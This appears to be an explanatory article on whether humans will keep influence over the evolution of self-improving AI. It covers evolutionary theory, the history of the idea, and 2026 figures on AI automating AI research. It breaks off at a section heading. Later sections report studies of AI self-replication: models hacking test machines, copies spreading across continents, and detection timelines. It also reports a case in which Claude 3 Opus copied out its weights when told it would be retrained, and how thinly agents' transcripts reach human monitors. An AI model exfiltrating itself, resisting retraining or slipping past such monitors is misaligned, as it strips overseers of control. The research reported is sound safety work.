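# Human influence over the evolution of self-improving AI

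## What does it mean to say that AI systems evolve?

In evolution by natural selection, a population changes because some of its members leave more descendants than others. Charles Darwin described this process in living things in 1859, but it does not require cells or DNA, and writers began to apply it to machines within a year. More recently, biologists, economists and computer scientists have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), because developers release AI systems in successive versions, build each version partly out of the last, run many copies of the ones that do well and retire the others. AI systems now do a growing part of that work themselves. Some writers conclude that people will lose the power to decide what AI becomes. Others answer that whoever controls reproduction keeps control, as animal breeders do even though they never had to do the work of growing an animal.

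Most current AI systems are built around a model, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the automatic process that sets them. A developer can copy the finished weights exactly, like any other computer file, and each running copy is called an instance of the model.

### The three conditions

On the usual account, natural selection requires three conditions. Members of a population must differ (variation). Offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population (heredity). Some variants must also leave more offspring than others because of the traits in which they differ (selection). A variant's fitness is the number of copies it leaves in the next generation, relative to its rivals. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale,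 Kulish et al., 2026) adds that heredity comes in degrees. Nothing new ever appears if heredity is perfect, and the population changes at random if it is very weak.

Where the three conditions hold, a population changes whether or not anyone wants it to. Suppose a share q of instances carry some trait, and each leaves w copies for every copy left by an instance without it. In the next generation, the share with the trait is qw / (qw + 1 − q). If w = 2, the ratio of instances with the trait to instances without it doubles every generation, so a trait that starts at 1 per cent spreads to more than half the population after seven generations.

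AI systems fit this scheme fairly well. According to Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), they multiply through deployment and distillation (training one model to imitate the outputs of another), vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Based on present trends, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect in *Evolvable AI* (2026) that AI capable of Darwinian evolution will emerge soon. The disagreement is largely about what counts as evolution. Lo and Zhao count ordinary copies and new versions, while Müller and colleagues also require that a system's components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve.

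A biologist can usually point to an individual animal, but in AI at least three things could count as the individual. What the other evolutionary terms mean also depends on that choice.

| | Running instance | Model version | Agent that edits its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual | One copy at work on a server | One set of trained weights | A model plus the program that gives it tools and instructions |
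| What passes on | The weights, exactly | Recipe, code, data, sometimes weights | The edited code |
| A generation | Hard to define, since a copy can start at any moment | The step from one release to the next | One round of editing and testing |
| Offspring | Another identical copy | The successor, distilled models, versions that outsiders modify | Edited variants that pass the test |

Researchers have already built self-editing agents. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system in which AI agents modify their own code, test the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. Other searches only look like the evolution of AI. In September 2026, OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents for about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents shared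 findings and built on promising ones, so their attempts at a proof varied and left descendants, but the agents themselves did not have to change.

Fitness also depends on the period over which it is measured. One model may run on many servers but leave no successor, while another never leaves the laboratory but produces outputs that are used to train every later version. The first looks fitter only if the period is short, such as a week. The argument about human influence concerns the traits of later AI systems, so fitness should be measured over the longer period and for lineages rather than single models. A lineage is a line of AI systems that inherit weights, code or a training recipe from one another.

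### One family, from training run to successor

M1 is the first model in an imaginary but fairly typical family of AI systems. A company's researchers choose the design of its network, the text and code it will learn from, and the amount of computing power, though AI tools may advise them and write much of the code used to build M1. A program then sets M1's weights without anyone choosing any of them. It gives M1 a passage of text, compares M1's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times.

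At this stage M1 can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, so it goes through another round of training. M1 produces several answers to a request, an evaluator scores them, and the program changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. An evaluator is the person, test or program that determines which variants survive. In this round it may be a paid human rater, an automatic check that a piece of code runs, or another AI model.

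The company usually ends up with several candidates that differ a little in data or settings. It ranks them using tests, and someone with authority reads the results and approves one. That approval is the clearest act of human selection in the process, even if that person knows the candidates mostly through their test scores.

Much of what happens to M1 after release depends on the market. Customers choose between M1 and competing models, and the company starts or stops instances to match demand. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy and modify them, and the company cannot recall the copies. Other companies may also train their own models on M1's answers, which passes M1's behaviors to a different family of models.

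The company then builds M2, which may start from M1's weights. For a large step, the company may prefer to start from random numbers, in which case M1 still contributes through its recipe and code, the text it wrote for M2's training, its judgments as a grader, and the revenue that pays for the computers. Later, the company switches M1 off. People are involved in most of these steps, and Lo and Zhao accept in their coexistence paper that humans still have considerable influence over which systems are deployed, funded and copied.

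### Artificial and natural selection

A breeder who decides which animals will mate practises artificial selection, whereas natural selection happens without anyone deciding, because animals that cope better with cold or hunger leave more young. An essay by Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, describes a computer version of each. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program that draws branching figures, called "biomorphs", from a short list of rules that serve as genes. A person picks the figures they like, the program copies those with small random changes, and within a few steps the figures resemble many different organisms. In the VENUS simulation by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues, small programs mutate and compete for a computer's memory, and each needs enough of a resource that flows steadily into every memory location. Where the resource was plentiful, programs that copied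 themselves and split appeared without anyone choosing them.

AI systems can evolve without wanting to reproduce. Biomorphs and the programs in VENUS have no such desire, and wheat has spread over much of the world's farmland without wanting anything. Similarly, a chatbot that customers like spreads because they like it, even if it has no plan to spread. A system could also come to have such a plan, which might well raise its fitness.

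*The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance* describes a further distinction Darwin made within domestication, between methodical selection, which is deliberate and has a goal, and unconscious selection, which has no goal. Darwin considered unconscious selection fundamental to the history of domestication, because natural selection continues to operate in environments that people have made. Both kinds occur in AI development. A company that approves the candidate with the best safety score selects methodically. Users who give higher ratings to an assistant that agrees with them select unconsciously if the company trains on those ratings, and probably none of them are thinking about what AI should become.

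Some philosophers would drop the distinction between artificial and natural selection. *The causes of COVID-19* reports Robert Brandon's view that artificial selection is a type of natural selection, in which the breeder is one more selective pressure. This view is defensible as biology, but it hides how much the pressure depends on people, which is the question here. The useful quantity is selection influence, the effect of human choices on which traits become common in later AI systems. It includes unplanned effects, so people can have a lot of influence but little control. Müller and colleagues describe two ends of the range of human influence. In their breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in their ecosystem scenario, competition in an open environment determines both.

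### Learned traits and designed variants

The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that parents pass on traits they acquire during life describes AI rather well, though he was wrong to think that giraffes have long necks because their ancestors stretched. Every copy of a model has whatever training put into its weights, and a successor that starts from those weights, or learns from the old model's answers, begins with what its predecessor learned.

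Variation also arises differently in AI systems than in biology. Mutations in DNA arise without regard to what the organism needs, but an engineer who changes a training recipe normally has a reason, as does an AI system that rewrites its own code. Farmer and Belin illustrate this with a giraffe that realises longer necks would help its offspring and engineers their genes accordingly. They assumed that the engineer could predict what a change to the genome would do. That is roughly true of code but mostly not of a model's weights, because hardly anyone can say what altering a given weight will do, even though anyone with the file can read its value. Developers design the training procedure and then test the model to find out what the procedure has produced.

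Lo and Zhao, in the paper on adaptation, try to work out how much faster this kind of evolution runs. In their model each individual takes one of two actions, a or b, and inherits a probability f of taking a. In each generation the environment rewards one action, the same for everybody: a with probability p, otherwise b. Individuals that took the other action leave no offspring. A lineage that always takes a dies out the first time b wins, so it pays to hedge, and the lineage with the fastest long-run growth has f exactly equal to p. Any other value costs it, in expected logarithmic growth per generation,

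p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

With p = 0.7 and f = 0.5 the cost is about 0.08, or some 8 per cent less growth in every generation.

If the environment changes so that f is wrong, the number of generations needed to bring the cost down depends on the mechanism of evolution. Under Darwinian evolution, each line keeps the f it inherited, and the population improves only as lines with a better f outgrow the rest. This can take arbitrarily long if the right f is rare at the start. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on the corrected f, so no individual needs to start with the right one. Under agent-directed evolution, Lo and Zhao's third mechanism, an individual can also produce several variants of itself, test them and keep the best.

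If learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution the slowest. More variants always help, but with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the gain grows roughly as 2 log n for n variants, so going from 10 to 100 only doubles it. On harder problems, the gain approaches a ceiling. The ranking also depends on the evaluator scoring the right thing. When it does not, extra variants bring the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner. The model has only two actions and includes no companies, so it cannot predict when any of this would happen, but it does explain why people who worry about AI evolution do not expect it to be as slow as biological evolution.

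### Does selection need reproduction?

One could object that M2 is not M1's child at all, because a company made it, quite possibly starting from random numbers. Papale and colleagues use "reproduction" for cases where parents have a privileged causal input on their offspring's traits, "replication" where the copying is very exact, and "re-production", with a hyphen, where something keeps producing similar entities that have no parents. Starting another instance of M1 is replication, and distillation looks like reproduction. A model that a company trains from scratch may be closer to re-production, with the company playing the role of the environment.

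Biologists generally hold that natural selection cannot work without reproduction. Papale and colleagues argue that it can. They replace heredity, which relates parent and child, with "memory", meaning stability in the mix of types across a whole population, whatever produces it. Their simulation contains two types of unit, A and B, neither of which reproduces. The local environment generates units at random, and each unit leaves a mark that makes the environment more likely to generate its type. At regular intervals, an extinction destroys every unit and leaves only the marks. Selection still favours the type that marks its surroundings more strongly. The simulation models changes in the numbers of existing types but adds no new mutations, so it leaves open whether new traits could build up this way. Papale and colleagues were thinking of the origin of life and do not discuss AI.

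This dispute matters less for AI than one might expect. M1 changes many parts of the environment that produces M2, including the company's code, text on the web, and what customers are used to. Whether this is called heredity or memory, M1's traits make similar traits more likely in M2, and the argument about human influence depends only on that.

### From Butler to Farmer and Belin

In an 1860 review of Darwin, the American botanist Asa Gray compared boats with species. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes this as perhaps the first published comparison of its kind. In Gray's comparison, owners improve their boats, keep the best sorts for each use and stop using the intermediate forms. Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who farmed sheep in New Zealand, turned the comparison into a forecast in his letter *Darwin among the Machines*. The Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed it on 13 June 1863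 under the name Cellarius.

Butler argued that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. The watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and so "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Butler expected these successors to treat people kindly, because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He wavered on whether machines would always need help to reproduce. He first wrote that this task will "remain always in our hands", but later suggested that machines may develop reproductive organs, since people have an interest in giving them some and machinery already makes machinery. He ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and adds that if this is impossible,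 our servitude has already begun.

It is hard to say how seriously he meant it, and two years later he was describing machines as extensions of the human body. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he raised the alarm again with a better argument. Many plants need bees to reproduce, and we still say they have a reproductive system. In the same way, a machine that needs other machines or people to make its successors can be part of a reproducing system, and so can an AI model that needs a company to copy it.

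In a 1990 Los Alamos report, republished as a book chapter in 1991, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin expected artificial organisms to appear within fifty to a hundred years. They thought people would design the first ones, which would then evolve into something else, and that economic incentives made this unavoidable. Their closest existing example was computer viruses, which copied themselves and had clear family trees but evolved only when programmers changed them, because random changes nearly always broke them.

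Farmer and Belin added to Butler's ideas an account of how control might pass from people to their technology. Cars already evolve, in a sense, as people alter the blueprints. Farmer and Belin expected the first artificial organisms to evolve similarly, with people rewriting their genomes for commercial ends, to the benefit of both people and organisms. But those genomes would be stored in computers in an easily modified form, and as the organisms grew more intelligent, they could take over the rewriting themselves. Farmer and Belin estimated that computers would have roughly the power of a human brain by about 2025, though they allowed that the estimate might be off by a factor of 1,000. They gave no date for the software, but they listed programs that can write other programs, which now exist, among the things still missing. They thought people would shape the drives of artificial organisms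 "at the outset, at least", and wanted people to start early. They did not argue in any detail that whoever stops rewriting the genome also loses influence over the result.

### The central claim

Later writers have tried to supply that step. The claim that people will lose their influence over the evolution of AI can be put as follows: as AI systems do more of the work of producing, testing and copying their successors, human choices will have less effect on which traits become common in later AI systems, and eventually too little for people to decide what AI becomes. It needs these premises:

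1. AI lineages go on meeting the conditions for evolution, so that versions differ, pass on their traits, and spread unequally because of them.
2. AI systems take over most of the varying, testing and copying, including self-improvement, the use of an AI system to produce a better version of itself or of its successor.
3. People who stop doing this work lose selection influence with it, even if they set the goals at the start and look at the results.
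4. People do not keep control of reproduction by some other route, such as the power to approve releases or to withhold chips and electricity.
5. Competition keeps companies, states and users from holding back, a premise that owes much to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that rivalry between developers favours AI systems that preserve themselves and gather resources.
6. The loss lasts, because people cannot take their influence back once they notice that it has gone.

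Anyone who thinks the outcome would be bad must also assume that the traits which spread without human choice will differ from the ones people would have chosen.

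## How much of the making, testing and copying of AI do people still do?

The claim that people will lose their influence assumes that AI systems take over most of the varying, testing and copying. Much better evidence on how far this has already happened appeared in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. The two companies know this work better than any outsider could, but they sell the systems they are measuring. Independent groups have contributed more on copying, because anyone can run tests on a model whose weights are public.

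### Writing the code

A new model starts out as code that prepares its data, defines its network and runs its training. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run programs by itself.

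Anthropic calculates this figure as the share of lines of code going into production that Claude wrote. It considers the figure conservative because the count misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, counting scripts and experimental code as well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and about seven months later he spoke as if this were true at Anthropic. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research disagreed in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* The May 2026 figure is more clearly defined, but it is still Anthropic's own count.

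Lines of code are also a poor measure of who decides what a program does. An engineer may describe a change in two sentences, then read and accept the 500 lines that Claude produces, and all 500 will be counted as Claude's. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The figures are better evidence that the engineer's job has changed. People at Anthropic still set the goal, but they often no longer need to work out how to reach it.

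### Running the experiments

New variants come largely from experiments. Researchers change the training data, the design of the network or the way of scoring answers, then train a small model and see whether it does better. Claude is already very good at these experiments when someone else has set the goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These multiples depend on how much room for improvement the original program left, so they are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

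In April 2026, Anthropic reported a more open-ended project, in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases.

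For its research as a whole, Anthropic has an R&D Automation Index, which it introduced in September 2026 in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions that matter here:

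- At AL3, AI "collaborates": it does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads": it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what work it requires, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it, all without a person.

Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so for at least 64 per cent Claude did much of the task under a person's close direction. Anthropic found no area at AL5. Even when Claude leads, a person still assigns the task and monitors it, so the word "leads" may suggest more independence than the definition does.

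Anthropic's own models produced these numbers by rating the company's internal records, which include Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. A rater that is always too generous to Claude would inflate the February figure too, so this bias could explain the index's level more easily than its steep rise. Part of the rise could still be an artefact if, for example, employees began to write more about what Claude was doing. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its data so they can monitor such figures.

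OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, claims that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff log 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. In June, the agents' total was still below the human total. An agent's workday is not necessarily worth as much as a person's, and an agent can spend one on an approach that fails.

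*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a sequel OpenAI published in November, reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents completing 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. The "intern" therefore seems less independent than its definition might suggest. If agents working alone fail at about two thirds of the tasks that fill a person's day, they can hardly be reliable at tasks that take several days unless a person steps in.

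### Choosing what to try

People still do more of the work of deciding which experiments are worth running. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings. Agent use grew across the phases between January and August 2026, but Help Net Security reports that high-level planning remained rare. Anthropic finds that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals in both engineering and research.

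Anthropic has tried to measure a smaller kind of judgement, the choice of the next step within a project. It collected 129 moments from real working sessions at which a researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It showed Claude models only what had happened up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model won 51 per cent of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

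Anthropic had picked moments at which the researcher went wrong, so the researcher's choices were fairly easy to improve on. When the company repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. This makes it less likely that the judge just favours other versions of Claude. It also means that the test cannot show who would choose better over a whole project, where good and bad moments are mixed and nobody knows in advance which is which.

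In a few research systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, AI already proposes changes and tests them repeatedly against a score that people have defined. Anthropic argues that AI may not need much more judgement than this to drive progress. It says most advances in AI come from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. If this is right, people could keep doing the most creative work and still contribute little to most of the changes from one model to the next.

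### Testing and judging

Programmers have long used programs to check whether other programs run, but AI now also makes judgements that used to need a person. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before the change can go in. Anthropic's engineers had missed the bugs that caused past incidents on its chatbot's website. When the company tried the reviewer on the old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of them.

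AI also judges how well AI works. Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. People could not have read so many sessions, but an AI judge's count is weaker evidence than one by independent human raters would be.

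Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest that people look at very little of this work. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions it analysed that month. A separate system checks the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person.

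Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. The monitoring system therefore sends at most about one transcript in a million to a person. The engineers who gave the agents their tasks presumably look at many of the results, so the human share of all checking must be larger. The monitoring is also meant to catch harmful actions, not to decide which model the company will release.

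People still make that decision. OpenAI writes that people judge which ideas and results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. For instance, OpenAI paused some of its training after a security incident in the summer of 2026. But, as with M1, the person who decides relies mostly on scores, and AI now produces many of them.

None of these figures covers the scores that shape a model's weights during training. That is a serious gap, because evaluation affects a model far more often during training than at release. A person who approves one release a month makes twelve decisions a year, while a training program may use millions of scores in the same time. The share of those scores that comes from human raters would be a better measure of the human role in selection than any of the figures above.

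### Copying by companies

Nearly all copying of AI is routine, because software starts and stops instances as demand changes. People gave up copying in this narrow sense long ago. They set the budgets and limits, but nobody approves each copy, which would be pointless with 30,000 agents running at once.

Producing a successor with new weights is harder for AI because it has to launch a training run. OpenAI's agents completed tasks of that kind on their own only about a third of the time. A large run also uses a lot of expensive hardware, so a company has good reason to require a person's approval.

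### Copying without permission

An AI system might also copy itself without anyone's approval. Copies that survived would form a lineage outside any company's control, so researchers have tested whether current systems could copy themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a system can copy itself if it tries (capability) from whether it tries (propensity).

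AI systems have clearly become more capable of self-replication. Air and colleagues report that success in self-replication evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Such percentages need careful interpretation because tests often score parts of the process separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task groups in RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark, but a task counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts worked. If the attempts are independent, a system with a 7 per cent chance of success on each attempt has about a 50 per cent chance of solving the task at least once in ten.

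Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process at once in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They told 32 AI systems to make a separate, running copy of themselves on a test machine the systems could access, and gave each system ten attempts. Eleven succeeded at least once. As model size rose from 14 billion to 123 billion weights, the success rate rose from 10 to 70 per cent. An earlier Fudan study had reported success rates of 50 and 90 per cent for two models. As BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* points out, those models were also following instructions.

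Air and colleagues at Palisade Research set a harder task, in which agents first had to break into the target machine. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model with 27 billion publicly available weights, produced a working copy of itself in 33 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent, against 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. But Claude was copying a Qwen model's weights, since it had no access to its own, so any descendants would belong to Qwen's lineage.

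The researchers also tested whether the copies could make further copies. In one trial, Qwen3.6-27B needed only one instruction to spread from one machine to three others, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment. In a longer series with a larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19 per cent for the first copy, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third. The copies had the same weights as the original and the targets differed, so the decline does not necessarily mean the copies were getting worse.

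These targets were much easier than most real ones, because the researchers had built a single weakness into each, left out the usual defences and told the agent where to look. A population of such copies grows only if each copy makes more than one working copy, on average, before someone shuts it down. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, a copy needs more than 1/s attempts, which is at least 4 at a success rate of 33 per cent and at least 17 at 6 per cent. Each attempt needs a different machine that is vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues suspect that finding such machines would be the main obstacle.

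Security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that large models are hard to move unnoticed, because sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network looks suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI, and that a copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a typical company needs ten days to notice an intrusion. This reply is stronger for small models, which fit on more machines and take less time to transfer.

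In their October study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) also examined small models. They found that models with 30 billion weights or fewer can complete many of the individual steps of replication on cheap internet-connected devices, but make mistakes when combining them. The much larger GLM-5.2 and models stronger than it could complete the whole process in simplified tests.

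This pattern is to be expected when every step has to work. If a process has eight steps and a model succeeds at each one 90 per cent of the time, the whole process succeeds only 43 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it succeeds 85 per cent of the time. A model can therefore seem very bad at the whole task shortly before it becomes rather good at it, which is one reason to take the steep rise between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 seriously.

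However, Anthropic had removed some security steps from the October tests, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. GLM-5.2 reached all eight test machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, but it was installing a much smaller model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. GLM-5.2 itself has 744 billion weights and ran on a separate server. Anthropic also ran a smaller model on 15 cheap TV boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens, or pieces of words, per second. At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and small models that copy themselves may be possible soon after.

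The UK institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. Other researchers have seen attempts in situations they had designed to provoke them. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. Its testers had first trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. A model's propensity to replicate may matter less than it seems, since a criminal or a state could tell it to spread.

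In all of these studies, the copies stayed on machines that the researchers had set up, and Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens* cautions that the October experiments do not show autonomous replication in the real world. The copies had identical weights and differed mainly in how the agents had installed them, so heredity was almost perfect and selection had hardly any variation to act on. A population of such copies could grow, but it would not evolve much unless the copies also retrained or modified themselves.

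### Chips and electricity

Every copy of an AI, authorised or not, needs chips, power and buildings to run, and people still control their supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train large models. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the equipment that prints their finest patterns. Electricity comes from utilities and, at some sites, from the data centre's own generators. AI helps to design chips and run factories, but people still build the factories, maintain the power lines and mine the raw materials. Anthropic says that chip fabrication and the expansion of power grids could hold back AI progress even if models keep improving.

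People also decide what the chips are used for. Mint reports that in a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development on safety, a share it could have set differently. This control is strongest for the largest models, which need thousands of advanced chips in a few places. It is much weaker for a model small enough to run on a TV box, because manufacturers have already sold those devices and nobody can easily take them back. People can at best make the devices harder to break into, or rely on their being slow.

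### How much faster does research go?

If AI did most of the work of AI research, research might go several times faster. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because earlier research found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. OpenAI also expects overall progress to be slower than one might infer from its figures on code and experiments.

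A simple rule, known in computing as Amdahl's law, explains why. Suppose that a share p of the working time goes to tasks that AI makes k times faster, while the remaining tasks take as long as before. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

If p = 0.8 and k = 10, the job goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would go only 5 times faster, because the remaining fifth would still take as long as it always did. (The 80 per cent of code that Claude writes is not the same as p, since writing code is only part of the working time.)

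In the same example, the tasks that AI does not speed up take 20 per cent of the time at first, but about 71 per cent once AI has sped up the rest. If people do those tasks, most of the time is now spent waiting for them, even though their work has not grown. Anthropic has already had this problem with code review, which became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code. The work where people still matter is therefore likely to come under pressure, because a company that wants to move faster has an obvious reason to automate it next.

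OpenAI's researchers already seem reluctant to work without coding agents. OpenAI reports that when it asked them what they would give up to keep their best agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. They may well have exaggerated in answering a hypothetical question, but they seem to regard the agents as more than a minor convenience.

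The table below sets out the human part in each step as of late 2026, with the most informative measurement and its main weakness.

| Step | What people still do | Best measurement | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Set goals, accept or reject changes | Claude wrote over 80% of merged lines at Anthropic in May 2026 | Fair: clear definition, but the company's own count, and lines do not show who decided |
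| Running experiments | Direct or supervise almost all of them | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August; OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone by October | Fair: two companies show the same trend, but both report on themselves |
| Choosing what to try | Most of it | High-level planning by agents remained rare at OpenAI | Weak: few numbers, and no good test over whole projects |
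| Testing and judging | Write scoring rules, review some results, approve releases | About 50 monitored transcripts a week reached a person at Anthropic | Weak: the figure leaves out other human checks and the scores used in training |
| Copying by companies | Set budgets and limits | About 30,000 agents ran at once on one Anthropic platform | Weak: it shows the scale of copying, but not who ordered it |
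| Copying without permission | Set up and end the tests | Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of non-refused runs | Good for ability in easy tests, poor for the outside world |
| Supplying chips and power | Nearly all of it | No single measure | Good in outline: the suppliers are well known, but AI's share of their work is not |

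## Does doing less of the work mean having less influence?

People who stop producing, testing and copying AI systems do not necessarily stop affecting which traits become common, although the argument that they will lose their influence assumes they do. A newspaper editor may write none of the articles and still determine what the paper is like, although only by choosing from what the writers submit. How far the same is true of AI depends on how traits spread, which evolutionary theory describes with an exact formula.

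### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price showed in the early 1970s that any change in a trait's average has two sources. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives this result, known as Price's equation, as the starting point for a theory of AI systems that design their own successors.

Let z be a trait that one can express as a number, w the number of successors a system leaves, and Δz the difference between a system's trait and the average trait of its successors. A system with w successors counts w times in the next generation, so the new average of the trait is E[w(z + Δz)]/w̄, where E means the average over the present population and w̄ is the average of w. Subtracting the old average leaves

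change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The first term is selection. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The second term is the change in the trait during transmission, when successors differ from the systems they came from.

Suppose z is the share of its own mistakes that an AI system reports to its user. Half of the systems report 80 per cent and the other half 40 per cent, so the average is 60 per cent. People prefer the first type and copy it more, so it leaves 1.2 successors on average, while the second type leaves 0.8. Selection then adds 4 percentage points to the average. But if every successor reports 5 points less than its parent did, transmission subtracts 5, and the average falls to 59 per cent even though people chose correctly. The problem gets worse with time because selection depends on differences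 between systems. Once the first type has replaced the second, the selection term is zero, but transmission can keep subtracting 5 points per generation.

Harris calls the transmission term the mutation term. In living things it usually lowers fitness, since most mutations are harmful, but each mutation is small and random. An AI system that designs its successor can make large changes in one generation, and its changes may go in the same direction every time. When engineers wrote the code and chose the training data themselves, they determined much of what changed between versions. As AI writes more of the variants, it determines more of the transmission term, and people have less influence over it.

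People can still affect this term indirectly. The scores used to adjust a model's weights during training help determine how one version differs from the last, so for model versions they belong to the transmission term. A test that determines which candidate the company releases belongs to the selection term. Someone who writes both the training evaluator and the release test therefore affects both terms of the equation without writing any variants.

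### The share and the strength of selection

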